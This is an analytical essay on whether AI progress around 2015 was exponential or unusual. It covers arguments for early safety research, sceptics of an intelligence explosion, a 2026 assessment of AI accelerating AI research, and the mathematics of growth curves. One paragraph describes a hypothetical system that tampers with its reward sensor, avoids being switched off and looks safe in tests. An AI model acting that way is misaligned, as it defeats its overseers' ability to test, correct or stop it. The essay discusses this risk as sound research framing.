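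Russell thought researchers would need years to agree on concepts and standards, and governments would need even longer to set up global regulation. Meanwhile, he expected commercial and military momentum only to increase. In February 2026, he was still criticising governments for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). That fits his warning that regulation would be slow, but it doesn't show whether an earlier start would have made it faster.

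The comparison is imperfect because the aliens say that they are coming and roughly when, whereas in 2015 nobody could say whether or when human-level AI would arrive. Chace reported that Russell refused to give a date. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark instead compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They argued that the chance of success in AI only had to be non-negligible to justify a modest investment.

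To show that experts can't safely dismiss such a chance, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But AI's history also has plenty of overoptimistic forecasts, and Muehlhauser dated the peak of its hype to 1956–1973. Together, the two kinds of error suggest that confident forecasts are unreliable, and the insurance argument depends only on that.

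A harder problem with comparing early safety research to home insurance is that a homeowner knows what the policy will pay after a fire, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be useless. Like insurance, the research makes sense only if it covers the right risk.

Early research looks more attractive when few people are doing it. In 2014 Russell and his co-authors wrote in The Independent that little serious research on AI's long-term risks existed outside four non-profit institutes. The first people in a field can choose the most useful problems, leaving less useful ones for later arrivals. If the total value of the work rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the 11th researcher would add about 95 times as much as the 1,001st. The true ratio is unknown, but it would be surprising if the 1,001st added as much as the 11th.

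That advantage can disappear quickly. Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 research groups had applied for Musk-funded safety grants by the end of March 2015. Applying for a grant is not the same as doing the research, but this level of interest suggests that a lack of money partly explained the neglect.

None of this makes 2015 unique. TIME noted that Russell used the same alien email in his 2019 book, still with an arrival in 30 to 50 years. The implied arrival dates therefore moved from 2045–2065 to 2049–2069. Russell was making a point about preparation rather than forecasting a date, and his point applies in any year when powerful AI may be decades away.

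### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

Open Philanthropy applied similar reasoning when it made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky made the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* using the organisation's usual criteria of how important a problem was, how neglected it was and how much progress a funder could make on it.

On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI", his term for AI on at least the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. To be as important as an otherwise equal problem that is certain to matter, AI would need stakes ten times as high if its chance of mattering is 10%, and a hundred times as high if it is 1%. He thought the possible harm from misuse or accidents was large enough to make up for the chance being only 10%. He chose 20 years because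 philanthropy often takes so long to produce results that even a date that far away was urgent for a funder.

Karnofsky thought the risks were neglected because few people in the large and growing AI field worked on reducing them. Those who did rarely had much experience in mainstream AI research. Musk was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, but Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

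His greatest doubt had been whether early work could help. He had given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case existing methods might still matter. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were already problems to work on.

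One such problem arises in reinforcement learning. An Atari program can act only inside the game, so it raises its score by playing well. A more capable system acting in the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then avoid being switched off. It might not discover this strategy until it was quite advanced, so it could appear safe in tests and become dangerous later. Researchers could start looking for designs that prevent this without knowing when such a system would exist.

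Karnofsky's colleagues had also asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoken to 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. Karnofsky worried that his advisers formed an "echo chamber". He also thought that transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away, that companies and academics might do the safety work anyway, and that publicity about the risks might lead to premature regulation.

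For these reasons he called the decision a risk worth taking. The organisation committed senior staff time more than money because it saw few projects ready to fund. It planned to review the choice after about a year.

Karnofsky was recommending how one funder should use its resources, and did not claim that 2016 was more important than other years. He wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus, but at a lower priority, even if transformative AI had almost no chance of arriving within 20 years.

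A case that the mid-2010s were special would have to combine Karnofsky's reasoning with Russell's. Deep learning had given safety researchers real systems to study, few people were studying them, and the companies building them were smaller than they later became. In 2005 the subject was even more neglected, but there was less to work on. A researcher or donor could therefore plausibly have achieved unusually much around 2015. Establishing this would require estimating what the same effort would have achieved ten years earlier or later, which neither Russell nor Karnofsky did.

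## The case that progress was irregular and would level off

Russell and Karnofsky argued for preparing early without claiming that AI was improving exponentially. Other writers denied that it was, or expected its growth to stop before long. Some of them also rejected the idea that machines would improve themselves at a runaway pace. That idea is a claim about the future and needs its own evidence. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the rest, and some have held up much better than others.

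### Bursts of progress on narrow tasks

In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), a computer scientist and a computational linguist in Gothenburg, wrote that progress in AI "has not been exponential in any meaningful sense". They thought it came in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts", like most breakthroughs in science and engineering.

Dubhashi and Lappin mainly objected to Kurzweil's inference from progress in hardware to progress in AI. Moore's law describes chips, which will eventually meet physical limits, and it doesn't imply that programs improve at the same rate. But they also said that faster processors and larger data sets were the driving force behind deep learning. The two claims are consistent, because better hardware can drive progress in AI without AI improving at the same rate. As with research spending, exponential growth in hardware brings only steady progress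 if each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. Still, anyone in 2016 who saw hardware as the driving force and expected hardware to keep improving had some reason to expect more progress in AI.

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought chips were a special case. A chip stores a yes or a no as the presence or absence of electric charge, so engineers could repeatedly halve the number of electrons without changing the answer. He saw no such process behind new ideas in AI. He called deep learning's success an isolated event because it had taken thirty years and nobody had seen it coming. He thought similar events might follow, but that no law determined how often.

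Bursts can still add up to exponential growth. If a breakthrough came about once a decade and each made systems ten times better, performance would look jagged from year to year but exponential over a century, much like Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves. Dubhashi and Lappin would have had to measure AI progress to show that it was not exponential, and they, like Musk, offered no measure. Their argument is stronger against forecasts, because if nobody can predict the next burst, the four good years after AlexNet are a poor guide to the four that follow.

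Dubhashi and Lappin also thought the recent gains were narrow. Almost all of them depended on large collections of labelled examples, although most of the world's data has no labels, and they were in specialised tasks such as recognising images rather than in general learning that requires complex reasoning. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. Dubhashi and Lappin could cite Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, the leaders of deep learning, who had made the same point about unlabelled data a year earlier.

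Language models later overcame this limit. They learn by reading text and predicting the next word or word fragment. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and the internet supplies an enormous number of examples. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training. One network could now handle many tasks, whereas DeepMind's Atari system had needed a new network for every game. Later models wrote software and worked through long mathematical arguments.

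Language models got most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, although companies also used human ratings of their answers, which are a kind of label, to turn them into useful assistants. Dubhashi and Lappin had correctly identified a major obstacle, but they could not have known that it would be overcome within about four years. The success of language models fits fairly well with their view that progress comes in unanticipated bursts, but it also removed one of their main reasons for thinking that general AI was remote.

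### Attention and the S-curve

In *Yes, But* (2015), Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, accepted that AI had been growing exponentially but expected the excitement to pass. He observed that the first doublings of a new technology attract little notice because the numbers are small. Later doublings look like a revolution, although they continue the same straight line on a logarithmic graph. He wrote that limits usually set in at about that point, the curve bends into an S, and the extreme hopes and fears disappear. He thought AI had reached that stage in 2015.

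A simple S-curve makes the argument more precise. Let x be the quantity, K its ceiling and r its early growth rate. Its percentage growth rate is then

r(1 − x/K).

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate is only 1% below its early value when the quantity reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. The yearly increase in absolute terms is largest at that halfway point, when only one doubling remains. So if public attention follows the size of the yearly increase, it will peak just as the exponential phase is ending.

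This works only for someone who knows that attention has peaked. Gershenfeld mentioned several things that were growing, including the number of layers researchers could train, but gave no ceiling for any of them. Attention can also begin long before the halfway point. The internet's growth became conspicuous in the 1990s, by Kurzweil's account, and the internet kept growing for decades. The excitement about AI in 2015 was small compared with what came later, and training compute kept growing steeply.

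Exponential growth sometimes stops without warning. Brooks gave three reasons: it reaches a physical limit, customers don't need any more, or the process was never exponential. For the second, he recalled a chart of iPod storage that he used to show research sponsors. An iPod music player costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and that capacity doubled every year to reach 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPod on sale that year held 128. Once a player could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection, buyers had little reason to pay for more.

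The iPod example is a good reason not to extrapolate from five points on a perfect line. It is less useful for forecasting AI, because 160 gigabytes was enough for music lovers, while it is hard to say how much AI would be enough for everyone. Brooks and Gershenfeld gave good reasons to expect any exponential trend to end, but neither had a way to predict when this one would.

### Earlier booms and a shortage of uses

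Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected disappointment for commercial reasons. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he compared deep learning to an innovation in pipes. Because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones, an innovation that makes every pipe cheaper could be worth a fortune, while one that helps only the largest pipes makes for dramatic demonstrations but is worth much less.

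Hanson thought deep learning was of the second kind. It works best with huge amounts of data and scarce, expensive specialists, whereas most of the value in prediction comes from using simple methods on small data sets. He quoted an expert's remark that most firms that want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is a statistical method, about two centuries old, that fits a straight line to data. Managers who didn't understand this were pushing their staff to use the fashionable method, and Hanson thought the waste might cancel out the gains from a few big successes.

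Hanson then compared the boom with a bold 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. He reasoned that if this were under way, companies trying the new methods should be succeeding at an astonishing rate, but he was hearing the opposite. Even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, the pace of automation would be within its historical range. To exceed that range, ten more occupations as large would have to be automated in the same period.

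Dubhashi and Lappin disagreed with him on this. They took seriously the reports that automation could eliminate up to half of Western jobs within a few decades, and called this job loss a very real threat, unlike superintelligence. So someone could doubt that AI was growing exponentially and still expect it to have large effects.

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also compared the boom with earlier waves of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He said that in each, people pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations. He granted that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but said it was no bigger than other jumps in seventy years of computing. He added that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that even a big idea usually needs many small ones to work. By then he expected human-level AI to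 be at least a century away.

The comparison with earlier booms provides a sensible base rate. If several have ended in disappointment, another set of striking demonstrations should not persuade anyone by itself. But there have been only a few booms, and they differed in important ways. In 2016, companies were already earning money from speech recognition and search. Hanson's evidence about failed projects was also second-hand. It came from one popular tweet and from what people in the business had told him.

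Hanson's pipe analogy depended on each firm having to build its own system from its own data. Language models changed that, because a company could train one large model and sell access to it, and small firms could use it without specialists or clean data. The boom also lasted longer than Hanson had said it could. Russell says investment grew about a thousandfold in the following decade, though he now warns of a bubble.

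Hanson has been more accurate about the economy. He wrote that the technology could not remake the world economy in two decades, a period that runs until 2036. It hasn't done so yet, as American output per hour is growing at about 2% a year.

### Good's intelligence explosion

A machine that improves itself could make all these comparisons with past technologies irrelevant. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

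Good didn't regard this mainly as a threat. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

It follows from Good's definition that the machine could design a better one. An explosion requires more, because the definition doesn't determine how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each machine takes twice as long to design as the last, or is only a tiny improvement, the process continues forever without exploding. Most of the later dispute is about the size of each improvement and the time it takes.

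Markoff (2016) reported in The New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion. They might have been wrong, but describing AI's progress around 2015 as the beginning of one was a minority view in the field.

### The complexity brake

I. J. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves agreed, and concluded that the wait would be very long. They argued that discovery slows as a science matures, an effect they called the "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to take the next step, and their theories become more complicated.

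They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity in 2045, which they thought would require a massive acceleration in brain science. They saw no such acceleration. In their view, insights about the brain came unpredictably between long periods of laboratory work, and new theories occasionally made scientists reconsider what they thought they had settled.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three routes to the necessary software in Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain, copying it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. Muehlhauser, who was much more open than they were to rapid progress in AI, shared their doubts about copying the brain. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measurements of how fast brain science or AI was moving, or how far either had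 to go. Both matter because even slow progress could be enough by 2045 if the remaining distance were short.

Since then, researchers have progressed mostly by building systems from scratch. They did not have to understand how people produce language before training a network to produce it, and they still understand only part of what happens inside such a network. So the complexity brake may well slow brain science more than it slows AI. It could still apply to AI research if each improvement in a learning method is harder to find than the one before.

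### Gains that shrink

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made the most systematic case against runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued that faster computers would not necessarily be more intelligent, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also doubted that human intelligence is a special threshold, just past which a machine could start an intelligence explosion. Those who believe this point out that people can design machines, but nobody knows whether people are clever enough to design one that could start an explosion.

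His argument about diminishing returns can be put in numbers. AI systems had often improved quickly at first and then stalled once researchers had found the easy gains. Suppose a machine redesigns itself again and again, but each gain is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 1 and first gains 0.5, its level approaches

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

After three redesigns it stands at 1.875 and after ten at 1.999. It can improve itself forever and never pass a doubling.

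The result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Each system below starts at 1 and gains 0.5 in its first redesign.

| Size of later gains | Level after 10 redesigns | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the previous gain | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine-tenths of the previous gain | 4.3 | 6 |
| 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, and so on | 3.0 | None |
| Always 0.5 | 6.0 | None |
| Always 50% of the current level | 57.7 | None |

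Only the last row is exponential growth. In the third row the gains shrink but the level has no ceiling, so diminishing returns don't always imply a limit. Growth without a limit can still be extremely slow, though, and that system would need more than 12,000 redesigns to reach ten times its starting level. Walsh's example proves that a system can improve itself endlessly without an explosion. Whether real systems would resemble the first row or the last is an empirical question, which he answered only with a general impression of how AI systems had performed.

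Another argument, which Walsh considered one of the strongest, was that doing a task well is different from being able to improve the way one learns tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that if people produced human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh saw no reason to expect that. Deep learning had become very good at recognising speech and objects, mainly because researchers used larger networks and more data, but this skill did nothing to improve deep learning itself. The algorithms "have not improved themselves", he wrote, and people had worked hard for every advance in their design. Humans, he argued, also find it much easier to get better at one task than to get better at learning in general.

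This argument was sound as an account of the mid-2010s, since a network that labels photographs can't suggest a better way to train networks. But it was weaker as a prediction, because it drew on systems that could each do only one task. A system that could read research papers, write programs and run experiments might help to improve learning algorithms.

Walsh still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056, though he thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. His date is close to Kurzweil's 2045. They disagreed much more about how AI would reach that level and whether machines would then take over improving themselves.

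### How much growth an explosion requires

The philosopher David Thorstad later developed this line of criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow as much as the hypothesis requires. Advocates usually have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person, and even a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase. The rapid growth would therefore have to last, and Thorstad pointed out that rapid growth often doesn't. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted the acceleration in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

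He gave several reasons why growth in machine intelligence would slow. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Physical resources also take time to expand, because people have to build factories and supply electricity. Finally, the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.

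Thorstad's last reason was that capability grows more slowly than computing power. He cited research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. This evidence depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as Walsh had warned in general terms. In chess, a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a steady rise in Elo means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent.

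Thorstad also examined the model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom divided the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Let I stand for a machine's intelligence and R for its recalcitrance. If the machine does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, then, in suitable units,

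dI/dt = I / R.

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows in proportion to its own square. This growth is hyperbolic, which means the percentage rate rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom chose falling recalcitrance, and in his example the formula reaches infinity after 18 months.

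He based that choice on Moore's law. If a roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of machines every 18 months, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant, because doubling chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. That correction matters less than it seems, because even if transistor counts doubled only every two years, the 2014 doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the 1971 doubling, so the effort per added transistor had still fallen enormously.

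Thorstad's other, better reply is that transistors are not units of intelligence. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anybody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom's model may therefore describe transistors fairly well and still be useless for predicting intelligence.

Thorstad thought that a claim as extraordinary as an explosion required much better evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom had offered, but he didn't say an explosion was impossible, and none of this shows that it is. He also argued that replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining discoveries easier. But it could greatly increase the number of researchers. The chip industry kept Moore's law going for decades by adding people and money, and copying a program is much quicker than training an engineer. The outcome depends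 on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

### AI in AI research by 2026

Researchers can now test Walsh's point about self-improvement directly. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR about eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

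METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%.

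People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but a gap between 12 and 2 is about what one would expect from Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times faster.

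METR acknowledged other weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes disagreements within METR's team.

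Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could give competitors a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

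McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express. AI now helps improve AI, at least at Anthropic, so Walsh's statement that learning systems did nothing to improve their own methods is out of date. His distinction between doing tasks and improving the way machines learn is still useful, though, because AI can speed up a lot of research work while the most important steps still depend on people.

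It is still unclear whether the acceleration will become an explosion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI designing its own successors, less than a year away. But one doubling of the pace could be the first of many or a one-time gain from a useful new tool. Good's argument depends on each speed-up causing another, and comparing two periods can't show that.

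The evidence from 2026 also doesn't apply to the mid-2010s, because the systems of that time could not write research code or design experiments. Walsh was right that the improvements came from people. Any exponential growth in AI around 2015 must have come from more researchers, more money, better chips and more data.

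## What an exponential curve can say about the present

Even if something behind AI's progress, such as the supply of computing power, grew exponentially around 2015, that alone would not show that the time was unusual, because exponential growth is common. In early 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially and doubles about every 70 years. Nobody would look for a turning point in the history of such an account.

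Exponential growth has no turning point, however fast it is. A date stands out only if the quantity reaches a level that matters for some other reason, if its growth rate changes, or if its growth is hyperbolic.

### The same view from every date

An exponentially growing quantity follows the formula

f(t) = A · 2^(t/d),

where t is the time in years, A is the level at t = 0 and d is the doubling time. After another s years the level is

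f(t + s) = A · 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) · f(t).

Moving any number of years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same number and changes nothing else. People who measure the level relative to that of their own time therefore see the same curve whenever they live. For all of them, the level was half as high one doubling time ago and will be twice as high one doubling time from now.

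The most recent growth also dwarfs everything before it, at every date. If the quantity starts at 1, its first n doublings add

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1,

and the next doubling adds 2^n, which is more than all the earlier ones together. This is as true of the fifth doubling as of the fiftieth.

A well-known statistic about science shows how easily this misleads people. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*. It sounds like a remarkable fact about 1963. But suppose the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every d years, and each lives for L years after starting. Those who started more than L years ago have died, so the share still alive is

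1 − 2^(−L/d).

If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives 45 years after starting work, the share of all scientists so far who are still alive is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. This share doesn't depend on the date. A reviewer of Price's book in The New York Review of Books noticed this in June 1963, and wrote that most scientific work had been recent ever since modern science began.

People kept using the statistic. Gastfriend (2015), in *90% of all the Scientists who Ever Lived are Alive Today*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, argued that if science was growing exponentially, the upheavals of the past 200 years were only the "tip of the iceberg". Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still put the share at 80 to 90%. Because the figure fits 1963, 2015 and 2021 equally well, it can't show that any of those years was special. Gastfriend's conclusion also depends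 on the growth continuing, and the share of scientists now alive doesn't show whether it will.

### The moving bend

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks almost flat for a long time and then seems to turn sharply upwards. Urban's figure stood just before such a turn, often called the "knee" of the curve. Kurzweil's 2005 book used the word for the stage at which growth becomes explosive. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of that book, the physicist and forecaster Modis objected that an exponential curve has no such point. Modis drew the same curve four times, stretching the vertical axis further each time, and the knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

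To see why, suppose the knee is the point where the line on the page becomes steeper than 45 degrees. The steepness of an exponential curve is proportional to its height, so it also doubles every d years. Stretching the vertical axis eightfold makes the line eight times as steep everywhere, so it passes 45 degrees three doubling times earlier. Changing the units from millions to thousands while keeping the same numbers on the axis moves the knee about ten doubling times earlier.

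The position of the knee also depends on where the graph ends. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and someone plots a century of its growth to fill a square. The curve becomes steeper than 45 degrees about 28 years before the right-hand edge, which is 1972 if the graph ends in 2000 and 1987 if it ends in 2015. With a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

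The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made the same objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He showed a curve of progress that became almost vertical at its right end. With ten more years added, the part that had looked vertical was nearly flat, and a new vertical part had appeared.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that growth becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". His example was again the internet. This argument is better, and it no longer depends on the shape of the curve. The internet mattered more at 80 million machines than at 80,000 because the world's population had not also grown a thousandfold.

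### Reaching a fixed level

If a certain level X matters, the date of reaching it can be special. The waiting time T follows from the formula for growth:

A · 2^(T/d) = X, so T = d · log₂(X/A).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and d is the time each one takes. Urban's forecast for computing power uses this calculation, with ten doublings still needed in 2015 and one expected each year.

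Usually nobody knows X exactly. The formula shows how far a mistake about the level shifts the date:

| Doubling time | Level wrong by a factor of 10 | By a factor of 1,000 | By a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 10 years | 33 years | 100 years | 199 years |

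Fast exponential growth helps forecasters by narrowing the range of possible dates. If the level needed is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, the date is uncertain by about 20 years when the quantity doubles every two years, but by only about five when it doubles every six months. Kurzweil estimated that imitating the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a range that computing would cross in less than seven years at one doubling a year.

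Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more, because the whole wait is proportional to it. A level a million times higher than today's is 20 years away at one doubling a year and 40 years away at one every two years. The formula also works only if growth continues at the same rate until then and reaching the level is enough to bring about the event. Kurzweil's range, for instance, covers only the hardware.

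The level must also be fixed. "A thousand times as much as today" is always ten doublings away, so it can't make any date special. Price used a better level, the size of the population. He noted that science had already grown by five factors of ten, and that two more would give two scientists "for every man, woman, child, and dog". A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. At the 10 to 15 years Price gave for each, that is 66 to 100 years, which agrees with his conclusion that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. Growth must clearly slow before then.

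Exponential growth also gives little warning. A quantity that is seven doublings away from an important level is still below 1% of that level. So people in 2015 couldn't conclude that human-level AI was far away just because existing AI was weak. They also couldn't conclude that it was near, unless they knew roughly what level it required.

### Growth faster than exponential

Hyperbolic growth has a special date built into its formula. Walsh compared 2^t, which grows exponentially, with 1/(1 − t), which grows hyperbolically. Both equal 1 at t = 0. At t = 0.9, the exponential has reached 1.87 and the hyperbolic curve 10. At t = 0.99, they have reached 1.99 and 100. As t approaches 1, the exponential approaches 2, while the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity.

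The value of 1/(1 − t) doubles whenever the time left before t = 1 halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Someone on this curve could therefore work out how much time is left from the data, because it equals the length of the last doubling. If that doubling took 20 years, the formula reaches infinity in 20 years. This doesn't work for exponential growth, because every doubling takes equally long. Walsh noted that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite.

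Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on Princeton CITP's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that world population had once grown by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Its doubling time therefore fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano was right that this growth was faster than exponential, and he agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. Population growth began to slow around 1970, decades before the population would have become infinite under the 1960 model that Thorstad cited.

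Kurzweil also had a chart that seemed to show hyperbolic acceleration across the history of life and technology. It plotted major events, from the origin of life to the computer, that followed each other at ever shorter intervals. Modis, who had collected the lists of events behind the chart, was the first to warn that the data were weak. One list came from a biology professor's homework assignment, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses.

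*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) extends the pattern into the future. In its exponential fit, each interval between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. The fit gave the next milestones as 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later change would become infinite. Modis didn't believe this and preferred an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2033.

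He also suggested that the acceleration might not exist. People remember recent events better and find them more important, so any list of milestones will be crowded near the date it was written. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. Kurzweil answered that a chart of this kind shouldn't be extended into the future and shows only that the pace has increased. But if memory explains the crowding, the chart doesn't show an increase either.

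### A change in the growth rate

A quantity can also speed up without heading for infinity. If its doubling time falls from two years to six months, its line on a logarithmic graph becomes four times as steep, which makes a corner. The corner stays at the same date whatever units the graph uses and wherever it ends, so it can mark a date in a way that a knee can't. Researchers later found such a corner in AI's training compute at about 2010.

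For the same reason, Kurzweil's finding that the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from three years to one is stronger evidence of an unusual period than exponential growth alone would be. Modis also objected to this argument. The measure divides the performance of computers by their price, and he thought each followed its own S-curve. A price on an S-curve falls slowly at first and then faster. While the fall is speeding up, growth in computing power per dollar speeds up too, even if performance grows at a constant rate. If Modis was right, the shrinking of the doubling time may be temporary, and Kurzweil would have no reason to expect it to continue.

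A corner in the curve marks the date when the growth rate changed, but it doesn't distinguish any later year from the others. If AI's inputs began to grow faster in 2010, then 2015 belonged to the faster period but was no more remarkable than 2013 or 2017. The period as a whole may still be unusual if it has to be short. A quantity that doubles every six months grows a millionfold in ten years, and few budgets or factories can grow that fast for long.

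### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

The simplest forms of the three curves differ as follows.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 + 2^(−t)) |
| Doubling time | Constant | Shrinks to zero | Lengthens until doubling stops |
| Line on a logarithmic axis | Straight | Bends upwards | Almost straight, then flat |
| Date that stands out | None | t = 1, where it becomes infinite | t = 0, halfway to the ceiling |

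On an S-curve, 2015 would have had a definite position, so many years before or after the midpoint. The trouble is that the early part of the curve gives almost no clue to where the midpoint is. Let E be the exponential that the S-curve resembles at the start, K the ceiling, and p the share of the ceiling already reached. The S-curve's height is then E/(1 + E/K), and the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a factor of

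1/(1 − p).

When a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is about 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the exponential is about 11% higher, and at 50% it is twice as high. Modis thought most people would accept that the curves had separated once the gap reached 15%, which happens at about 13% of the ceiling.

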